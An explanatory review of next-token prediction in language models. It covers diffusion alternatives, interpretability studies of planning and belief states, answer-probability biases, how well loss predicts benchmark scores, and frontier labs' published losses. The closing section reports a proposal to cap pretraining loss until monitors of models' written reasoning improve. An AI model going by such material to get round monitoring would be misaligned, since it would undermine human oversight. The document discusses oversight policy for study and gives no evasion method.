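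Google made DiffusionGemma by converting Gemma 4, an ordinary left-to-right model, with less than 10% of the tokens used to train the original, so most of its training was still next-token prediction (Thakoor, 2026, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*). The model refines the tokens in each 256-token block together and produces about 20 tokens per pass. The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* gives its speed as 1,107 tokens per second, compared with 303 for a Gemma 4 model of the same size, but DiffusionGemma scored lower on all six quality tests.

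### Why most models still train left to right

Training models on other targets can test whether next-token prediction causes most of the faults people attribute to it. The path-star failure disappears under several of these targets, but on small graphs it also disappears when researchers keep next-token prediction and change the training examples. Masked diffusion reduces the reversal curse. Other faults remain. The Decoder reports that iLLaDA, which doesn't write from left to right, can get stuck in reasoning loops on harder tasks. The hallucinations that Kalai and colleagues derived from calibration would remain too.

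Left-to-right training remains the norm. Sander Dieleman, who researches diffusion at Google DeepMind, wrote in August that modern language models are "by and large" autoregressive, meaning that they generate one token at a time. In *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026), he attributes this to how well parallel training with teacher forcing scales. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes "virtually all production language models" as autoregressive and gives the same reason, along with simple sampling and good perplexity.

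Masked diffusion also learns less from each training pass, because it hides and predicts only half the tokens on average. Nie and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that it needs 16 times as much computation as next-token training to reach the same likelihood, though they object that the two losses aren't directly comparable and that likelihood is an indirect guide to performance on tasks. During generation, a model with a causal mask can store and reuse its calculations for earlier tokens, because later tokens never change those calculations. LLaDA can't do this, since every token it fills in can change the internal state at every other position.

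Multi-token prediction has spread because it avoids these drawbacks. It keeps the next-token head, the causal mask and parallel training, and even if the extra heads don't improve quality, developers can use them to generate text faster.

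## Studies inside trained models: what prediction teaches

Extra targets train a model to compute information that is useful for predicting later text. Ordinary next-token training does this to some extent even without them, and researchers have examined trained models to find out how far ahead that information extends.

### Why the training signal reaches further than one token

In "I took a long walk", the causal mask hides "walk" from the computation at "took", but the loss on "walk" can still change how the model processes "took". To predict "walk", the model attends to what it computed at earlier positions, including "took". If a different result at "took" would have made "walk" more probable, training adjusts the parameters to bring the result closer to it.

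Write $\ell_j$ for the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ for the parameters as the model uses them at position $i$. All positions share the same parameters, so the gradient, which determines the update, is a double sum:

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_j \ell_j=\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve each position's own prediction, and those with $j>i$ train each position to be useful to later ones. Next-token training therefore rewards preparing for later tokens, although the path-star failures show that this signal can be too weak to teach a model to look ahead.

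### Blocking the signal from later tokens

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why a model's internal activity might help with later tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes something because it will help later, even though it is useless for the next token. With "breadcrumbs", the features that best predict the next token happen to help with later ones too. For example, recognizing that a text is a recipe helps to predict both the next word and the hundred after it. Internal activity would contain information about later tokens under either explanation, so finding such information doesn't distinguish between them.

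To separate them, Wu and colleagues trained models without the terms in which $j>i$. Later positions could still read what earlier positions had computed, but the losses at later positions no longer influenced those computations. The resulting increase in loss measures how much the model gains from pre-caching.

The first experiment used a task that requires a model to compute values in advance for later positions. Each position received a random number $x_n$ and a switch. If the switch was off, the right answer was $x_n$. If it was on, the answer was the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A position's answer never depends on the sine of its own number, but if the model computes that sine in advance, it doesn't have to compute ten sines at once at a later position.

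When the switch was on 30% of the time, a two-layer transformer had a scaled error of 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after training with the later signal blocked. A model that always answered zero would have scored 1.26. Ordinary training still worked when the switch was on only 1% of the time, even though about 90% of the sines would never be needed. The error was 0.10, compared with 1.10 when the signal was blocked.

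The effect was much smaller on ordinary text. These are the losses of models with the design of the smallest GPT-2, trained from scratch on passages of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Signal from later tokens blocked | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The model with the blocked signal still got 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier tokens, so breadcrumbs explain most of what this small model gained from context. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where there is little earlier computation to draw on, but soon fell behind.

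Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia, a family of open models, using sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap widened with size from 70 million parameters upwards. They started from models that had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so part of the gap may come from having to undo what those models had learned.

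A small average gap can also hide a large difference on particular tasks. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit number, a model with ordinary training got 99% of products right, compared with 26% for a model trained with the signal blocked. Padding shorter numbers with zeros, which add no information, helped the ordinary model but hurt the other one. The ordinary model had apparently learned to use the extra positions for calculations it would need later.

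### Rhymes chosen before the line

These experiments used passages of only 64 tokens, so they provide little evidence about longer plans. Rhyming couplets are a useful test of planning because the writer has to lead up to the last word of the second line. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, writes them. They trained a second network to imitate part of the model's computation using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognizable concept, such as a particular word.

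Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise and choose the rhyme only at the end.

They then changed these features in the original model to see whether the output changed. Suppressing "rabbit" steered the line towards "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the model end its line with the added word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about moonlight, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". When they tried the intervention at each position in the carrot poem, it affected the last word only at the line break.

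The model had therefore stored a target word and built a line around it, one token at a time. How often it does so is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their second network missed some or because the model didn't always plan. The 70% figure doesn't show how often the model plans, because it measures how well an added word controls the line, and "green" doesn't rhyme with "light". The researchers also say that their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they present are successes.

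Claude 3.5 Haiku had also gone through post-training. The experiment shows that a model which writes one token at a time can plan, but not that it learned to do so from next-token pretraining alone. To show that it did, researchers would have to find the same mechanism in the base model.

### How common planning is

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets out two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, and must also cause it to write a context that suits the word. Being able to read a future word from the model's activity isn't enough, since a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has very predictable output without needing to plan.

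Their simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an", the model has to plan the noun first. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. In couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time but seldom planned far ahead.

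Other studies of open models disagree about small ones:

- *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested how well a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from a model's internal activity. Within the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, the line break held clearly more information about the rhyme than later positions did only in the largest model tested.
- *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for the mechanism from the Claude study in much smaller models. Over 8,640 generated lines, changing features at the line break did not control the rhyme, and the models chose it only when they came to write it.
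- *What's the plan?* (2026) used simpler ways of steering a model's activity and reported evidence of planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

Model size explains only part of this disagreement, because the last study found planning even in small models. The difference in methods may also matter. A search for individual features could miss a plan spread across many of them, as *Planning or Improvisation?* acknowledges, while cruder steering might still change that plan. But a model has to record the sound at the end of the first line to rhyme at all, and steering that alters this record could change the rhyme even if the model picked the word at the last moment. A change to words in the middle of the line is better evidence of a plan.

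Rhyme may also be unusually easy to study. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) suggests that rhyming sounds have their own features because poems and nursery rhymes are common on the web. It found no comparable features for code or cooking, so this method can't show whether models plan in those areas.

### Beliefs about what produced the text

A model can also prepare for later text without choosing a particular word, by keeping track of the situation the text comes from, such as who is speaking or which step of a recipe comes next. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using artificial data from processes whose internal states they knew.

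Their introductory example is a process that writes 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats this forever. It has three hidden states, depending on which of these comes next. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has to infer the state from the tokens. Let $\eta$ be a row of probabilities, one for each state, and let $T^{(x)}$ be a table of the chances that the process writes $x$ and moves from one state to another. After the observer sees $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new beliefs

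$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so that dividing makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the observer reads 1, 0, 1:

| Tokens seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
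| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

If the first token is 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random bit, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. After "1 0 1", only one state is possible. The next token is as uncertain as it was before the observer read anything, but the one after it must be 0.

The first, third and fourth rows imply the same next-token probabilities, so a model could treat them as the same and still predict the next token equally well. But it would predict badly one step later, unless it worked out the difference again from the earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues therefore expected trained transformers to keep such beliefs distinct.

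They trained small transformers on two other processes and looked for a weighted sum of the internal activity that reproduced the correct beliefs. For one process with three states, the possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the same fractal appeared in the transformer's activity. The pattern emerged gradually during training and disappeared when they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different inputs.

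The second process writes two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Many distinct beliefs about this process give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations of them, while differences in next-token probabilities explained only 31%. No single layer contained the full set of beliefs, but all the layers together did. This fits Hu and colleagues' point about the Belief State Transformer, that a good next-token predictor need not gather everything useful into one output.

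These processes had three to five states and two or three tokens. Human text has far too many possible situations for a model to store a separate probability for each, so it would have to compress them, and the experiments don't show how. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the transformers used these representations to update the probabilities of the states. But they showed that next-token training can teach a network to represent the process behind its data in more detail than predicting the next token requires.

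### When the answer is an unlikely piece of text

What a model learns from predicting text can also get in the way of other tasks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that models would do worse when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text, even if probability has nothing to do with the task. Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

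A coded message has only one correct decoding, so the probability of that text as ordinary English, $P(\text{output})$, shouldn't affect a model's answer. But if the model can't decode some letters with certainty, it will favour the possible output that looks most like normal text. GPT-4, for example, decoded the invented name "Annathon" as "Annabeth".

McCoy and colleagues tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Their probable answers were sentences from news reports. To make improbable ones, they replaced some of the words with unlikely alternatives and then shuffled the order. These are the results for GPT-4 and for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning:

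| Task | Model | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | GPT-4 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | GPT-4 | 97% | 53% |
| Decode a shift cipher | o1-preview | 92% | 47% |

The probability of the answer seems to matter in its own right, apart from any difficulty the model might have with rare words because it has had less practice with them. When GPT-4 encoded sentences instead of decoding them, so that the ordinary English was the input, the gap was only 21% to 11%.

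Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. When the answers were ordinary sentences, GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one place and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. Shifts of one and three are common in online text, while a shift of two is rare. A system that had learned the general rule would have decoded messages with all three shifts.

McCoy and colleagues attribute these effects to next-word prediction, but the Bayesian argument doesn't depend on predicting words in order. Any model that learns which texts are probable, including one trained to fill in blanks, could rely on that knowledge when the answer is uncertain. The effects also persisted in GPT-4, which had undergone post-training.

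The o1 figures come from a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Reasoning raised accuracy a great deal but did not remove the effect of answer probability, and o1 also wrote more hidden reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. Task frequency made little difference to o1's accuracy on most of the original tests, but it did affect accuracy on harder ones. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse.

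More recent tests suggest that the frequency of a task matters less than it did:

- Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, had models decode seven-letter words with all 25 possible shifts. With a simple prompt to reason step by step, OpenAI's o3-mini got 98.4% right at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o and 44.2% for Llama 3.1 405B.
- *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that the reasoning model o4-mini had a particularly large lead over GPT-4o on Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet and is rarer in training text than shift ciphers.
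- *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) had six models count letters. Their combined accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with a lot of it, and the two Claude models made no mistakes either way.

None of these three tests compares probable answers with improbable ones. The cipher test in *Strategy-Induct* took its words from the most probable of five groups in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), an earlier study that did vary probability. The size of the effect in current models is therefore uncertain. Near-perfect scores on easy tasks can't rule it out, because an answer's prior probability has little effect on the output when the model has little uncertainty about the answer. Measuring the effect would require problems that the strongest models still sometimes get wrong, or a comparison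 of how many reasoning tokens those models use for probable and improbable answers.

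## Comparisons across many models: loss and performance on tasks

Before starting an expensive training run, developers want to predict how well the model will perform tasks. They usually predict its loss from the planned amounts of computation and data, then predict its task scores from the loss. Researchers compare many models to find out how reliably loss predicts these scores.

### From computation to loss to task scores

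Losses are fairly easy to predict. For a fixed amount of training data, the loss of a model with $N$ parameters closely follows

$$L(N)=L_\infty+\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where developers estimate $L_\infty$, $N_0$ and $\alpha$ from small models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, describe the best case for getting from the loss to a score $y$, which is a straight line once the loss has been exponentiated:

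$$y=a\,e^{cL}+b$$

Early attempts to predict scores directly from computation gave noisy results, and many researchers found that going through the loss made the forecasts steadier.

Predicting a model's task score from its loss is still much less reliable than predicting the loss itself. The loss changes smoothly as models get larger, so researchers can extrapolate it from smaller models. But it is an average over all kinds of text, while a task tests performance on one kind, and the tokens that depend on a rare skill hardly affect that average. If small models all score at chance, researchers also can't use those scores to predict when larger models will start to improve.

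### Models with equal losses

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested them throughout training. On each of 12 tasks, the scores for all three sizes fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. A small model that reached a given loss late in training scored about as well as a large one that reached it early. The pattern held for 28 smaller models trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and for most of the published figures on Meta's LLaMA models.

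The rank correlations between loss and score ranged from −0.80 to −0.996, but almost any two measures of progress will correlate strongly, because losses fall and scores rise during any successful training run. The curves for different model sizes also coincide, which is stronger evidence of a link between loss and score.

On eight of the tasks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were English and Chinese exam questions and school mathematics problems in both languages, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The exam questions' multiple-choice format can't be the obstacle, because scores on a reading test in a similar format rose from the beginning. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tasks are harder.

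Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined "emergent abilities" as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Du and colleagues used these loss thresholds to define them by loss instead of size. To see how the two definitions connect, suppose that $L_\infty$ is 1.8, $\alpha$ is 0.3 and a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.4. Reaching a loss of 2.2 then takes 3.9 billion parameters, so the ability seems to appear between a 3-billion and a 7-billion model. With more training data, a smaller model would reach the same loss and gain the ability too.

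Critics had argued that sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, so Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. The threshold remained with both measures. The Brier score improved before the loss fell to 2.2, but it got no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 0.25. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their tokenizer and training text.

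### Models from different developers

Du and colleagues' models all had the same data, tokenizer and design. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public base models that differed in all three. They measured each model's loss in bits per character on recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, which the models were unlikely to have been trained on. They compared these losses with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks in three matching areas: general knowledge, coding and mathematics.

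The correlation was about −0.95 within each area and −0.93 overall. A straight line predicted a model's overall average with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points, about as much as rewording the prompts can change the score. Two models with unusual designs also fell close to the line for coding.

Loss predicted scores much better when it was measured on text that suited the task. Loss on web pages was a much weaker predictor of mathematics scores, and loss on code was a much weaker predictor of general knowledge scores. When models solved mathematics problems by writing programs, their loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted the results better than their loss on either alone.

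Some models scored higher than expected from their losses. Alibaba's three Qwen models gave unusually high probabilities to even the least predictable tokens of two mathematics benchmarks, a sign that their training data had included some of the questions. Huang and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the calculation for mathematics. DeepSeek's coding models also scored above the line, perhaps because of task-specific training data, though this was a guess. Training on material that resembles a test can evidently raise the score without an equivalent drop in loss on ordinary text.

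### Equal losses with unequal results

Loss doesn't fully determine ability, even among models with the same training data. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) showed this with models trained to fill in hidden words in artificial text. Known rules generated the text, so the researchers could calculate the lowest possible loss. To test what a model had learned, they trained a simple classifier to recognize features of a sentence's grammar from the model's internal activity.

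| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil the tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of exact probabilities had the lowest possible loss but the worst results on the tasks, because the probabilities alone gave the classifier less useful information than a trained model's internal activity did. Liu and colleagues also found that larger models beat smaller ones by 2 to 7 percentage points at nearly the same loss, and that models kept improving on the tasks after their loss had stopped falling.

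They attribute the differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss changes when the parameters change slightly. They proved that, among models with the same minimal loss, the randomness in ordinary training favours flatter ones. In their experiments, the flatter models did better on the tasks.

These effects were strongest when the loss was close to its minimum. Du and colleagues object that large language models are far from that point, and that people usually prompt them instead of training a new classifier on top. The experiments show that models with equal losses can have different abilities, but not how much large models with equal losses differ in practice.

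### How often scores follow a smooth trend

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues (2024) and found that only 18, or 39%, closely followed the straight-line formula. As the loss improved, scores on the other 28 either fell, changed direction, varied erratically, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

A lower loss may help on more than 39% of tasks, because Lourie and colleagues counted sudden rises in performance as failures of the formula, although Du and colleagues' thresholds would lead us to expect them. A task too hard for every model in the study would also show no trend. The 39% is better read as a reason to check the shape of the curve before extrapolating from small models.

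More seriously, the choice of text for measuring the loss can reverse a comparison. Gadre and colleagues had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a different collection. Lourie and colleagues plotted these models' scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, against their losses. The RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models scored higher when it was measured on programming languages. A model can predict code badly and still be good at conversation, so its conversation score can look high for its loss on code.

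The details of a test also matter. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but improved steadily in another study, which used different prompts and a different number of answer choices. The second study found no trend on a set of yes-or-no questions, but only because its models had such similar losses.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced part of the problem to the way researchers score multiple-choice tests:

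1. They calculate the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write.
2. They divide this by the total probability of the answers on offer, which gives the correct answer's share.
3. They mark the question right if the correct answer has the largest share.

The loss on the correct answer depends only on its own probability, whereas the final mark also depends on each wrong answer. If the correct answer to a question with four options has a share of 0.4, the model is right when the other three have 0.2 each but wrong when one of them has 0.6. A model can therefore get better at predicting the correct answer and lose the mark, as in this invented example:

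| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Probabilities of the wrong answers | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.15, 0.03, 0.02 |
| Loss on the correct answer (nats) | 3.91 | 2.30 |
| Share of the correct answer | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Mark | right | wrong |

The large model has learned what kind of answer fits the question, so it gives both the correct answer and a tempting wrong one a higher probability. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong answers usually rise together as models use more computation. But for any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

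They measured the effect in five model families by calculating, for each question, how strongly the score correlated with the computation used in training. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of questions. After the division in step 2, that share fell to 40%. Marking answers right or wrong reduced it further, and using the Brier score instead did not reverse the drop caused by the division.

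The mechanism explains why the result on a single question is so erratic, but scores on whole tests can still be predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the fluctuations don't simply cancel out in an average, because a shift from one wrong answer to another can change the mark in ways that depend on the question. But Huang and colleagues found that average scores on several multiple-choice tests followed the loss closely. The mechanism doesn't apply to tasks where the model writes its own answer. The correlations are with computation, so they don't directly measure how well the average loss on ordinary text predicts a score.

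### Long documents

Huang and colleagues gave every model at most 1,900 tokens of context. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that the link between loss and performance is much weaker for long texts, citing three studies in which perplexity on long texts did not match how well models understood them.

Most tokens in a long document are predictable from the last few sentences, so a model can have a low average loss without using anything from earlier pages. For example, *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that Llama 2's perplexity was comparable to that of models built for long texts, even though Llama 2 can use only 4,096 tokens of context.

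*Giraffe* (2023) reports that perplexity rises sharply when a text is too long for a model to handle at all. But at lengths a model could handle, perplexity was less sensitive to declining performance than a test of retrieving facts from the text, and it ranked the models differently.

Lowering a model's perplexity on long inputs does not necessarily restore its ability to reason over them. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) tested a method for extending a model's context window on long arithmetic problems. At 8,192 tokens, twice the length used in pretraining, the method cut Llama 2's perplexity from over 100 to 4.39, but the paper warns that this improvement overstates how well the model can reason over long inputs.

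Fang and colleagues propose measuring perplexity only on tokens whose prediction depends on distant context. The survey reports that their measure, LongPPL, restores a strong correlation with performance on long texts. If so, next-token probabilities contain information about this performance that averaging over all tokens obscures.

### Longer pretraining and worse fine-tuning

A base model with lower loss doesn't always produce a better assistant after post-training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used example conversations to fine-tune copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the copies trained for longer were better. Afterwards, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3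 trillion, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. It was no better than a copy trained on 1.5 trillion.

They call this "catastrophic overtraining" and attribute it to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their parameters. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of small models, it did more damage to models that had trained longer. At first, further pretraining improved a model by more than it increased this damage, but eventually the added damage outweighed the improvement.

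They proved a version of this for a simple network that learns strong patterns first and weak ones later. If $\sigma_n$ is the strength of the $n$-th pattern, $d$ the number of inputs and $\gamma$ the size of the noise, learning that pattern changes the loss after noise by at least

$$\sigma_n\,(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)$$

Once $\sigma_n$ falls below $2d\gamma^2$, this is positive, so learning another pattern makes the disturbed model worse.

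OLMo-1B had trained on 3,000 tokens per parameter, which is far more than usual for a model of its size and well above the 20 that a well-known rule recommends. A 7-billion-parameter version showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. These experiments don't show whether a larger model would decline with more training.

The amount of text may not be the main cause. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, point to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and which developers usually lower towards the end of pretraining. When the developers of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, began to lower the learning rate, the damage from fine-tuning rose sharply and the model's predictions became more sensitive to noise. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is partly correlational.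 Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, yet the longer-trained ones were more fragile. But a longer run on such a schedule also includes more updates at a low rate, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

Fine-tuning with smaller updates can reduce the damage, though Springer and colleagues found that this sometimes made the model worse at the new task. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that, among nine models pretrained with different settings, stronger weight decay led to better results after fine-tuning on reasoning problems. The best model before fine-tuning was not always the best one afterward.

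### Better predictors than the loss

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used measurements that take little compute, as loss does, but with different text and statistics. They ran each model on worked solutions written by stronger models and recorded its next-token probabilities. From these they calculated 10 statistics, such as how often the solution's next token was among the model's five most probable tokens. They averaged each statistic in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model's predictions were uncertain.

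They then ranked 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six difficult tests of science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The correlations below are averages for tests that played no part in choosing or fitting the predictor:

| Predictor | Rank correlation with test scores |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| Loss on worked solutions, weighted by a stronger model's probabilities | 0.33 |
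| One statistic | 0.54 |
| Three statistics combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 combined | 0.81 |

The figure of 0.36 doesn't contradict the much higher one from Huang and colleagues. They studied only base models because, they argued, post-training makes a model a poor predictor of ordinary text, whereas Patel and colleagues' models had all gone through post-training. Unsuitable text can't fully explain the lower figure, though, because the loss on worked solutions did no better.

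The 0.81 may be somewhat inflated. Patel and colleagues fitted the combined predictor to the scores of 60% of the models on four of the tests, then used it to rank all 18 models on the other two. Strong models tend to do well on every test, so the predictor could have partly learned which models were strong.

Using their statistics on tiny models, they also predicted which of two training data sets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model, and were right more than 85% of the time. Reaching that accuracy by testing small models directly on the tasks took about 10,000 times as much computation. In a third experiment, they predicted the final scores of one 7-billion-parameter model from the first 6% of its training. Their average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on the loss, although the loss-based forecasts were better on three of the ten tasks.

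No single statistic was best in all three experiments. In *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, Patel (2026) argues that a few worked solutions will always be easier to obtain than a full test environment. But the model reads a correct solution under teacher forcing, so these statistics can't directly measure how well it recovers from its own mistakes. Patel and colleagues have not yet tried the statistics on agents.

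### What a correlation across models can establish

Newer models usually have better designs and train with more computation on more and cleaner text. Their developers may also include more material that resembles popular tests. Most of these changes both lower the loss and raise scores. A correlation between loss and scores across public models is therefore good evidence that a similar new model with a lower loss will score higher, but weak evidence that lowering the loss in some other way would have the same effect.

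Comparisons between models trained on the same data come closer to isolating the relationship between loss and task performance. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) in which models with the same pretraining data and the same loss had similar abilities, even when they differed in size, design and tokenizer. The relationship changes when the data changes, as the CoQA comparison shows.

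Deliberate changes to training are even more informative, because they can change loss and performance independently. Liu and colleagues made a model worse at its tasks while leaving its loss almost unchanged. Springer and colleagues improved a base model, but the assistant they made from it was worse. When Teoh and colleagues trained models to predict their own internal states, average test scores rose slightly even though perplexity got worse.

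Having many models can also make a comparison look more precise than it is. Only 19 of Huang and colleagues' 31 models were general-purpose, and these came from seven developers. Models from one developer often share data and methods, so they don't count as independent evidence.

A high correlation also depends on comparing models with widely different losses. Huang and colleagues' overall figures imply that average scores had a standard deviation of about 8.4 percentage points. If the models' losses had been only a quarter as spread out, the same line and errors would have given a correlation of about −0.53 instead of −0.93. If the line predicts a gap of 3 points between two similar models, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the model with the higher loss will still score better about a quarter of the time.

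## The loss records of frontier laboratories

Until late 2026, outsiders couldn't make such comparisons with the strongest models, because the leading companies kept their losses secret. In November OpenAI published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5, measured on part of its own codebase that it keeps out of training. Anthropic published a loss curve for its Claude models in December. Both companies consider the loss useful for research, but they disagree about how far it can be used to set a speed limit for the industry.

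### The case for a single number

In OpenAI's post, Pachocki links three losses to new abilities:

| Base model | Loss (nats per token) | Typical probability of the true token | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |

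The third column is $e^{-L}$, the inverse of the perplexity. It has risen by only 10 percentage points, but small gains per token compound over a text. Between GPT-4 and the mathematics model, the loss fell by 0.15 nats per token, which makes a typical 100 tokens of real code about 3 million times more probable.

Pachocki's main argument is that the loss remains a useful measure even after models outgrow particular benchmarks. Most modern tests would make little sense for GPT-2, and GPT-4 came close to the maximum on the tests of GPT-2's day, but researchers can use the loss to track progress across all of these models. They also don't have to guess which abilities to test for, which helps because new abilities keep surprising them. Research teams have put years of effort into lowering the loss, and they would probably have found an easy way to do so without making models more capable if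 one existed. Instead, a lower loss has kept bringing broader ability.

The mathematics example is weaker evidence than it looks because it is a single observation. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs began when it switched to the model with a loss of 0.76. Mowshowitz accepts this account but doubts that it shows the lower loss caused the jump, since everything about these models keeps improving at once. As Pachocki concedes, nobody could have known beforehand what a loss of 0.76 would bring.

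Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One candidate for this milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out. Further limits would follow. The proposal is urgent because AI could speed up pretraining research as abruptly as it did mathematics, perhaps as soon as 2027, and Pachocki doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. A limit on loss would apply no matter how much of the research AI was doing. Pachocki thinks the next new abilities should appear at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but nobody knows what they will be.

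The post concedes four weaknesses:

- Companies use different test sets and training data, which makes their losses hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
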